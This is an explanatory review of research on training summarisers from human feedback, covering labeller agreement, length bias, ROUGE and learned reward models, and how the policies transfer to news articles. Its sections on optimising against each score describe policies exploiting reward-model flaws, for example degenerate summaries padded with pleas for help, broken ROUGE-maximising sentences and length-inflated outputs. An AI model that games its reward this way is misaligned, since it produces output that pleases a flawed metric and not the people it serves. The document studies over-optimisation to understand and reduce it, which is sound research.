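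### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues changed almost every part of the procedure.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point of the main policy | Pretrained model | Supervised baseline |
| Labeller's task | Pick the best of four | Compare two, on a 9-point scale of confidence |
| Number of judgements | 60,000 | 64,832 |
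| Collection | Continuous, during training | Large batches between training runs |
| Labellers | Freelancers, with Scale AI in charge of quality | About 80 contractors, with the researchers in charge |

The 2019 and 2020 teams collected similar numbers of judgements, but each four-way choice in 2019 counts as three preferences. By that count, the 2020 team had about a third as many preferences to learn from, so its gains were not due to having more labels.

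Before hiring many people, the researchers compared summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few labellers and wrote instructions. New labellers then went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some of these comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labellers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and some discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. They earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per comparison, which reduced the incentive to rush.

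The labelling website also made shortcuts harder. Labellers had to read each summary and write down what they took it to mean before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story could miss, and it would be hard for a labeller who only checked for copied sentences.

The 2020 instructions also defined a good summary in more detail. They listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The only fault the 2019 instructions listed for Reddit summaries was including information that was not in the text. The 2020 list made it clearer to labellers that an accurate summary could still be poor.

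The 2020 policies copied much less than the 2019 ones. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by the overlap in pairs of adjacent words that appear in the same order in the summary and the post. This overlap was 46% for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and 53% for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, compared with 49% for each policy's supervised baseline. These figures are not on the same scale as the 2019 counts of whole sentences, but neither policy was just copying text from the post.

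The starting point may have contributed to this as much as the labellers did. The combined model of 2019 also began as a supervised baseline, and it copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences even though it learned from the original labellers. The 2020 team changed the labellers, the instructions, the starting point and the size of the model together, so the effect of each change can't be determined from its results. The published NeurIPS meta-review of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) found little technical novelty but praised the strong results at large scale.

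### Agreement after the changes

The 2020 labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices between two summaries would agree half the time, so these rates look better than the 2019 ones partly because the task had fewer options. A fairer comparison is how far each rate lies between chance and perfect agreement. The 77% rate is (77 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 54%, of the way.

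| Pair of judges | 2019: agreement | 2019: distance from chance | 2020: agreement | 2020: distance from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and labeller | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| Two labellers | 46% | 28% | 69% | 37% |

On this measure, the researchers agreed with each other no more than in 2019, but the labellers agreed with the researchers much more. The labellers also now agreed more with the researchers than with one another, the reverse of the 2019 result. This would happen if they were applying the researchers' standard but each making some errors of their own. The 2020 figures are somewhat inflated relative to 2019, because Stiennon and colleagues left out pairs on which either judge had no preference.

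All of the 2020 figures in the table concern pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, the type of pair the researchers had judged most often. They estimate that labellers agreed with them 73% of the time across the whole training set, and the rate was the same in the final evaluations. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

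One hard case is a post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both problems but claims that she doubts whether to try on dresses, which she never quite says. The other is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying and causing offence. Four labellers chose the summary with the error and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example to show that labellers must sometimes trade accuracy against coverage.

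When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some disagreement must therefore come from details that one person missed, though discussion can also persuade people without making their judgements more accurate. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per pair, because it wanted as many different comparisons as possible. It also tried discarding low-confidence labels, but the reward model became less accurate. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with the others did not help either.

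### Results on Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues scored each model by how often labellers preferred its summary to the human-written reference. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy scored 61%, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy scored about 70%.

Those win rates come from comparing each model with the references. The paper does not report how often labellers would choose the small policy over the large supervised model, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives an estimate. The small policy's 61% win rate corresponds to odds of 1.56, and the large supervised model's 43% to odds of 0.75. The ratio is 2.07, so labellers would choose the small policy's summary about 67% of the time if the formula holds.

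Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary that made any claim not found in the post, however minor, could get at most 5 for accuracy. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy beat its supervised baseline on all four measures, with the largest gain in coverage. For overall quality, it received the top mark 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised baseline and 23% for the reference summaries.

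The post about the beach date shows this kind of difference. Its author had had a girlfriend for three years but had never been on a date. He had met a girl at a festival a few days before posting, and they were going to cycle to the beach the next day. He was nervous and excited, and wanted tips.

In his own summary, the poster describes a first date after three years in a relationship and says he is terrified. A reader would probably conclude that he had just come out of that relationship. In the supervised model's summary, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do, but the summary omits that this is his first date. The policy's summary includes the first date, the cycling, the request for tips and his mixed feelings, though it leaves out how the two met and uses a word to thank the reader. Stiennon and colleagues chose this post because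 it is short, so it may not be typical.

### The effect of length

The policy's summary of the beach post has 28 words, while the other two have 21 and 25, and its summaries were generally longer. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that its models adapted until they wrote as much as the limit allowed. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so some of the improvement in coverage could come from length alone.

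To estimate how much, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. For system A against system B, it has the form

P(A preferred) = σ(a − b + c · log(length of A / length of B))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two systems, and c measures how strongly labellers favour length. The regression fits these numbers to the labellers' choices. When both summaries have the same length, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the last term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is therefore σ(a − b), an estimate of how often people would prefer A if both systems wrote equally long summaries.

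The policy's summary of the beach post is 28/21 times as long as the reference, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.29. If c were 1 and the two systems were equally strong, the longer summary would win 57% of the time.

Controlling for length lowers the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the references from 70% to 65%. Its odds of winning fall from 2.33 to 1.86, so length had multiplied them by about 1.26. Stiennon and colleagues also say that length explains about a third of the gap between this policy and the supervised model of the same size. That comparison differs from the five-point drop because controlling for length can also change the supervised model's score. When the researchers grouped summaries by length, the policy beat the supervised baseline at every length.

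The regression assumes that extra length helps every system equally, but ratings of news summaries in the same paper suggest that it doesn't. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rise of 1.28 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, whose news summaries were short, and 0.14 points for the much longer references. Reddit summaries vary less in length because of the dataset's limits, so the error there is probably smaller, but the 65% is still an estimate.

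Whether to remove the effect of length depends on what the summary is for. Stiennon and colleagues treat length as part of the task. The unadjusted 70% is the better figure for someone who wants as much information as possible in 48 tokens, because using the space well is part of that job, but someone who values brevity would give the policy less credit.

### References, baselines and judges

Labellers gave the reference summaries the top mark less than a quarter of the time, so a summary could beat them without being excellent. A NeurIPS reviewer called such references "usually noisy". OpenAI says that the references are not of the highest possible quality and that its models have probably not reached human-level performance.

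The quality of the references also limits the supervised models. A model that imitated the references perfectly would win about half its comparisons with them, so the large supervised model's 43% is close to what can be expected from imitation. Making such a model ten times larger mainly helps it imitate better. The policy learned from people's preferences, so it did not have this limit.

The supervised models were competent by the standards of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues trained their 6.7-billion-parameter model on news in the same way, it scored slightly higher on ROUGE than the best published systems of mid-2019. The researchers report that they trained the supervised baselines for Reddit with less precise arithmetic than the policies and forgot to correct this handicap before the human evaluations. They estimate that it affected the supervised models' training loss less than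 a 20% difference in size would, so it matters little when a policy is compared with a supervised model ten times its size.

Using the same group of labellers to train and to judge the models is a more serious weakness. Ziegler and colleagues called this practice "perilous" in 2019 because it shows only that a model has learned to satisfy its labellers, including their quirks. The 2020 evaluations also relied on the labellers who had supplied the training data. About 44% of the comparisons used to train the final reward models were between a reference summary and a model's summary, the same kind of comparison used to measure the headline win rates. The supervised models were not trained on these labellers' preferences.

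The 2020 team responds that its labellers' judgement was close to its own. In the final evaluations, labellers agreed with the researchers as often as with each other. To guard against drifting standards, the team also repeated comparisons between supervised summaries and references in most batches, and the results stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the shortcut of 2019 was gone. But the researchers had written the instructions, trained the labellers and dismissed those who agreed with them least. They describe the goal of the task as producing summaries that are good "according to our judgments". Readers with no part in the training would have provided a stronger test of whether other people like the summaries as much.

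### The missing demonstration baseline

The comparison does not show whether training on human preferences improved the model more than training on good examples would have. Paid labellers spent thousands of hours carefully producing the data used to train the policy, while the supervised baseline had only the Reddit summaries. A fairer baseline would have been a supervised model trained on summaries that labellers had spent the same number of hours writing, but this was too expensive.

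Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning alone took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, equivalent to running one graphics processor for ten and a half months. OpenAI argues that the method takes less computing than building a larger model, since a small policy trained this way beat a supervised model ten times its size. That is a reasonable argument about computing, but it doesn't show that the labellers' time was better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

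It is hard to guess how the test would have turned out. If writing a good summary takes three times as long as comparing two, labellers could have written about 21,600 summaries in the time they spent on 64,832 comparisons. The supervised baseline had more than five times as many reference summaries, but of much lower quality. The researchers also expect reward models to be more useful for tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a long time to produce, because people can often recognise good work that they could not easily do themselves. Summarising a Reddit post is not such a task, so it is poorly suited to testing that prediction.

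Several of the same researchers came closer to the missing test a year later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models of up to 175 billion parameters to summarise whole novels. The method splits a book into passages, summarises each one, and then summarises the summaries until only one is left. Labellers wrote summaries of passages for the model to imitate and compared summaries that the model had written. The imitation baseline therefore learned from trained labellers' work rather than from casually written reference summaries.

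The model trained with reinforcement learning still did significantly better than the imitation baseline, but it matched human-written summaries for only about 5% of books. In the best-rated summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the imitation model breaks off to introduce a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, while the reinforcement learning model keeps to the events of the presidency.

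This makes it less likely that the 2020 advantage came entirely from poor references. But the policy usually started from the best supervised model, so it benefited from both the labellers' summaries and their comparisons. We therefore can't tell from its lead over the baseline whether writing summaries or comparing them was the better use of the labellers' time. Wu and colleagues also compared the two methods separately on sections of books and found that reinforcement learning had "better scaling properties". That result is more direct evidence in favour of comparisons, though for longer and harder texts than Reddit posts.

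## Whether ROUGE and learned reward models measure what readers prefer

People judged the finished summaries in the OpenAI experiments, but the policy learned from a score. The method therefore depends on how closely the score matches people's judgement, and on whether the match holds once a policy has learned to raise the score. Researchers who had trained summarisers on ROUGE had already found that it did not always hold.

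### ROUGE as a reward

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three versions of a news summariser. One imitated the CNN/DM reference summaries, one used reinforcement learning to maximise ROUGE-L, and one combined the two objectives. The researchers saw two weaknesses in imitation. During training the model always continues from the reference's own words, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes, which accumulate when it writes without a reference. Imitation also rewards only one summary, although an article has many acceptable ones.

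For each article, the reinforcement learning version writes one summary by sampling words and another by taking the most probable word at every step. Its loss is

(ROUGE-L of the most-probable-word summary − ROUGE-L of the sampled summary) × log p(sampled summary)

When the sampled summary scores higher, the bracket is negative, so training lowers the loss by making that summary more probable. When it scores lower, training makes it less probable.

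Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows their average ratings alongside the ROUGE scores (out of 100) on the whole test set.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L as the reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
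| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Maximising ROUGE-L alone gave the best scores in the table and the worst ratings. Its summaries tended to end in short, broken sentences. For an article about Jenson Button failing to start the Bahrain Grand Prix, the summary starts sensibly and then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." That summary still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the imitation model's, because ROUGE counts matching words whether or not they form a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

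Training with both the ROUGE reward and the imitation objective beat imitation alone on ROUGE and on both ratings, so ROUGE can be a useful reward if something else keeps the text readable. The imitation objective did that here, much as the KL penalty later did in OpenAI's experiments.

Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, avoided broken sentences by limiting what the reward could change. They used reinforcement learning with a ROUGE reward only to train the model that selects sentences from the article, and a separate model trained by imitation rewrites them. On 100 news articles, people ranked the results above those of a 2017 system by See, Liu and Manning for both relevance and readability. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, found that a ROUGE-L reward raised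 every automatic score they used. They then added a reward that gives extra weight to important words and another for logical entailment, and people preferred the resulting summaries to those of See and colleagues. But both comparisons were with another group's system, so they do not show how much the ROUGE reward contributed.

### Ratings of single summaries

Researchers designed ROUGE to rank summarisation systems, and it does this fairly well when its scores are averaged over many documents. Reinforcement learning is a harder use for a metric because each summary has to be scored individually.

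Suppose one system is slightly better than another, and the random error in each ROUGE score is ten times the true difference between the systems' scores. On a single document, the better system would get the higher score only about 53% of the time. Averaging over 10,000 documents shrinks the error by a factor of 100, so the better system would score higher almost every time. This may partly explain why some researchers described ROUGE's correlation with human judgement as high and others as weak.

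In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues tested ROUGE on individual summaries, using ratings that Chaganty and colleagues had collected in 2018 for 500 CNN/DM articles. Each article had a reference summary and summaries from four systems, including Paulus and colleagues' imitation and combined models. Five crowd workers rated the overall quality of each of the 2,500 summaries from −1 to 1. Böhm and colleagues counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the best two for its article.

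The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the ratings was 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Only 39% of the summaries classed as good by ROUGE-1 were good, and 57% of the good ones were missed. The eleven other automatic scores in the test were little better: none had a rank correlation above 0.33, and more than half of the summaries classed as good by each score were not. The 2,500 summaries include the references, which are news highlights and match themselves perfectly whatever readers think of them. Weak highlights may therefore account for some of the mismatch.

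The group then trained a reward model that scores a summary from the article alone, without a reference summary. BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, turns each of the two texts into a list of numbers, and a small network converts the two lists into a score. The best version was trained on pairs derived from the ratings, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as OpenAI's reward models. On held-out articles, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with readers' ratings, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good were good.

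Most of the improvement comes from BERT. With an older type of encoder that had to learn mainly from the 2,500 ratings, the correlation was 0.32, hardly better than ROUGE. This fits Christiano's memory that a 2017 prototype, which also used an older kind of network, was unpromising.

### Training on the learned reward

A better correlation is useful only if it leads to better summaries, so Böhm and colleagues trained summarisers on their reward. In their first test, which compared three extractive systems, five people rated summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

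| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD (Böhm and colleagues) | Learned from ratings | 39.6 | 2.52 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| Sentence selector of Chen and Bansal | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 |

Readers ranked the systems in the opposite order to ROUGE. Length probably helped the third system's ROUGE score, because its summaries averaged 94.5 tokens, compared with about 85 for the other two systems. The third system also repeated text in four of the 30 summaries, which readers disliked.

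These systems differed in more than their reward. NeuralTD trains from scratch on each article, and Böhm and colleagues gave it a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. OpenAI's labellers later preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries, so the bonus alone could explain some of NeuralTD's lead.

Their second test better isolates the effect of the reward. They took Chen and Bansal's full system, including the rewriting model, and changed only the reward for selecting sentences, with a limit to keep the summaries about as long as before. Three people rated both versions on 20 articles. The average rating rose from 1.75 with ROUGE to 2.20 with the learned reward, while ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2. The learned-reward summary was rated higher for 75% of the articles, and the ROUGE summary for 15%. Six of the ROUGE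 summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-reward summaries. Twenty articles is a small sample, but the difference in average rating was statistically significant (p = 0.0057).

Neither version was reliably accurate. One article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The rewriting model can cause such errors, and the learned reward did not influence that model.

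### Agreement with labellers

Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE and their reward models on pairs of summaries that a single model had written for the same post, so a score could not do well just by rating a better model's summaries higher. The next table shows how often each score agreed with a labeller's choice of summary.

| Compared with a labeller's choice | Samples from the 6.7B supervised baseline | Samples from the 6.7B policy |
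|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Choosing the summary that copies more | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Probability under the 6.7B supervised baseline | 54.3% | 47.3% |

On the supervised samples, the larger reward model agreed with labellers almost as often as labellers agreed with each other. ROUGE did no better than always choosing the longer summary. On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, the larger reward model agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, about as often as the labellers did, while ROUGE agreed with the researchers 59% of the time.

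The last row of the table uses a summary's probability, which imitation training is designed to raise. Probability is a poor guide to quality partly because it favours short summaries. Each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1, so the longer summary was more probable in only 26% of pairs from the supervised model.

All the scores agreed less with labellers on the policy's summaries, and so did other labellers. Two good summaries are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. To estimate how much this matters, suppose that each labeller independently picks the better summary of any pair with probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability

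p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 70.8% between labellers on the supervised samples implies that each picks the better summary about 82% of the time, and agreement of 60.4% on the policy's samples implies about 73%. Even a metric that always ranked the better summary higher would therefore agree with a single labeller only at these rates.

The larger reward model covered 61% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on the supervised samples and 54% on the policy's samples, so most of its decline is what one would expect from closer pairs. ROUGE covered 21% on the supervised samples and none on the policy's. These estimates are rough because the 60.4% has a standard error of about six points and real pairs vary in difficulty.

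The link between ROUGE and summary length seems to disappear on the policy's samples. The longer summary got the higher ROUGE score 60% of the time on the supervised samples, but only 50% of the time on the policy's. Labellers leaned towards longer summaries in both sets.

Another likely cause for the reward model is that the policy has learned to avoid the faults that lower its reward, so its summaries no longer differ in those faults. The remaining differences are more often ones the reward model detects poorly.

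ROUGE also ranked systems incorrectly on TL;DR. OpenAI's policies scored slightly lower than the supervised baselines, although labellers clearly preferred the policies. ROUGE may rank systems well when all of them learned to imitate references, but its scores don't reflect when a model has learned to write better summaries than the references.

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added only about 3.3 points. At that rate, gaining another 5 points from data alone would take about 1.5 million comparisons. The trend must also flatten eventually, because labellers disagree with each other.

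### Altered summaries and the bias towards length

Agreement rates do not show which features of a summary the reward model responds to, so Stiennon and colleagues built pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be clearly better and counted how often the reward model scored it higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
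| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | The same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary of a tifu post | The same with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |

ROUGE-1 gave a perfect score to the earlier example of the mother who sued her son, even though the roles were reversed. Both reward models nearly always detected this kind of error, without using a reference summary.

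In the final row, the added question is pointless because people post on tifu to confess blunders, not to ask for advice. The smaller reward model still scored the summary with the question higher about two thirds of the time. Many of the other training posts did ask for advice, so the model had probably learned the shortcut of rewarding such a question whether or not the post asked one. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake, but it was much worse at penalising a repeated title.

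In a more natural test, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. Other labellers then chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which.

| Effect of the edit on length | People chose the edited version | 6.7B reward model scored it higher | 1.3B reward model scored it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |

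Judging from the overall averages, only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary. On the rest, the larger reward model chose the improved version almost exactly as often as people did. When an improvement made the summary shorter, people were 12 percentage points less likely to choose it, perhaps because some cuts removed something useful, and the larger model was 23 points less likely. About half of the model's bias towards length therefore matches the labellers' own choices, and the rest exaggerates them.

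Some single edits changed the reward sharply. Changing "pining after a guy" to "pining after my ex" raised it by 0.69, enough to double the odds that people would prefer the summary. But the reward fell by 0.64 when a labeller corrected a summary about a friend who had smashed the writer's phone. The summary had said that the writer lost a good friend, and the labeller changed this to a good phone.

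### Optimising against each score

Errors like these have a limited effect when the reward model only ranks ordinary summaries, but they matter more during optimisation, which favours summaries that the model wrongly scores highly.

Stiennon and colleagues first compared ROUGE with learned reward models using best-of-N selection. They generated up to 2,048 drafts per post with the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, selected the best draft by ROUGE or by one of three reward models, and asked labellers to compare it with the reference summary. As the number of drafts grew, selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by a reward model, and its best result was well below theirs. ROUGE did worse even though it used the reference summary for each post, which the reward models did not have.

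Choosing the best of 2,048 drafts moves the output only 6.6 nats from the starting model. Reinforcement learning can go much further, so the researchers also trained policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with different KL penalties. Three of these policies, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the supervised baseline, so halving the penalty multiplied the distance by five.

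Optimising the policy lightly against the reward model improved its summaries, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, the share of labellers who preferred the policy's summary to the reference levelled off and then fell, while the share predicted by the reward model kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preference.

The most extreme policy for which Stiennon and colleagues print samples had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends with a plea for help. Its summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge uses nearly the same words, including the misspelling "postponees".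 Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

These samples seem to exaggerate the reward model's known biases. They are long, and nearly all end with a plea for help, similar to the pointless question that the smaller reward model favoured. The paper's final policies stopped at 14 and 18 nats, where labellers still liked the results.

### Measuring over-optimisation without people

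A detailed curve of this kind needs many thousands of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. (Leo Gao of OpenAI is not the Gao who worked on APRIL.) This "gold standard" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models and then scored the results with the gold model. The prompts were general instructions of many kinds, not posts to summarise.

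They describe the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the initial improvement and β determines how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at log d = α/β, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

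Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, about 6 nats from the starting model. The formula then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000 drafts, about 10 nats from that model.

Larger reward models and more data both allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

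In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but it did not increase the gold reward at any given distance from that policy. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same thing with human judges, who found summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average reward, even though the reinforcement learning policy had the larger KL divergence.

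Random error explains part of over-optimisation. If a reward model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, then selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. When both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is illusory. But quality would still never fall as the score rose, and Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Something else must contribute, most likely the lack of labels for texts as strange as the gymnastics summary.

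### Later measurements

Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to win rates assigned by the language model GPT-4. The formula has half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence does about as well, so the evidence for that exact formula is weak. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

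Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat each possible response as having a quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that may move at most K nats from its starting point, and that learns from M comparisons, can improve average quality by at most

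σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy knows nothing about the quality of the others. The expected best of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 log n), so the gain from more data grows very slowly.

In the most favourable case, p = 1, the 64,832 comparisons from 2020 would support a gain of at most 4.85σ, and twice as many would raise the limit to 4.99σ. The formula also suggests that the optimisation distance K should grow with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Doubling the data therefore justifies moving only about 0.7 nats further, the same distance as doubling N in best-of-N.

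Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts on subjects such as code and mathematics, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. But it levels off instead of falling, so it describes how much improvement the data can support, not the collapse that OpenAI's labellers saw.

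They also describe methods that reduce the damage. Some combine several reward models, so that a policy gains less by exploiting any one model's errors. Others lower an output's score when the reward model is uncertain about it.

### What is still unsettled

OpenAI's 2020 curve is based on human judgements of summaries, but it covers one early reward model. The 2022 and 2026 studies cover many reward models, but they use another model, called the gold model, in place of people, and their prompts are mostly not summaries. A gold model's labels are also more consistent than people's. Gao and colleagues always marked the output with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas OpenAI's labellers disagreed with each other on roughly three pairs in ten. The general shape of the curve probably carries over to summaries, but the distance at which human preference peaks may not.

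This makes it hard to decide when to stop training a summariser. A KL divergence that is safe for one method or reward model may be too large for another. Researchers can show people new samples during training, but that brings back some of the expense the reward model was supposed to save.

It is also unclear how to correct the bias towards length. Labellers partly share the reward model's preference for longer summaries, so removing it entirely would overcorrect. The editing test gives a rough idea of how much the model exaggerates this preference, but only for small edits that these labellers made to summaries of Reddit posts.

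## Whether training on summaries carries over to other material and tasks

Learning from human comparisons produces a policy and a reward model, and either could be useful beyond the material it was trained on. The policy might write good summaries of other kinds of text, or even do other tasks. The reward model might still predict what people prefer when the texts or tasks change. Either can carry over without the other. For example, a policy that has learned to include the main point of a Reddit post may do the same for a news article, even if the reward model is poor at choosing between two news summaries.

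Perhaps only the procedure carries over, so that researchers need new comparisons for every task but can train on them in the same way. OpenAI, for example, reused the whole procedure to train InstructGPT on general requests.

### A Reddit-trained policy on news

Stiennon and colleagues gave CNN/DM articles to the policy they had trained on Reddit posts, without further training, and labellers rated its summaries from 1 to 7. They asked labellers to put less weight on whether sentences flowed than they had for Reddit, because the reference summaries were originally bullet points. The table shows the average ratings and, in the last column, the increase in rating associated with each extra 100 characters within a single system's summaries. T5 has 11 billion parameters and the other models have 6.7 billion.

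| System | Average length in characters | Average rating | Rise per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| Supervised baseline, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Policy, trained on Reddit comparisons | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Supervised model, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| T5, trained on news | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |

The policy scored 0.84 points higher than the supervised baseline it started from. That baseline scored slightly lower than the pretrained model, so imitating Reddit summaries had not helped it with news, although the examples of good summaries in the pretrained model's prompt may have raised that model's score. Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the pretrained model averaged 4.11, the supervised baseline 4.26 and the policy 4.86. At both sizes, most of the improvement on news came from the human comparisons rather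 than the reference summaries.

Copying does not explain the larger policy's ratings. About 51% of the adjacent word pairs in its news summaries appeared in the same order in the article, compared with 57% for the Reddit-trained baseline, 69% for T5 and 76% for the pretrained model.

The policy is hard to compare with the news-trained models because its summaries were much shorter. It had learned to write summaries of under 48 tokens and kept to roughly that length on news, so its summaries were little more than half as long as theirs. One randomly chosen article reports that a Dutch firm hired two pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The policy summarised this accurately in one sentence, and a labeller gave it 5. T5 used three sentences, added the robots' cost and designer, and got 7. The supervised model trained on news described where the robots came from and what they cost but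 left out the event, and got 4.

The last column of the table allows a rough correction for length. Suppose the supervised news model had written 175 characters instead of 300. At 0.37 points per 100 characters, its rating would fall by 0.46 points, to 4.94, below the policy's 5.25. The same correction takes T5 from 5.92 to 5.50, still a little above the policy. Stiennon and colleagues likewise find that the policy nearly matches T5 at similar lengths.

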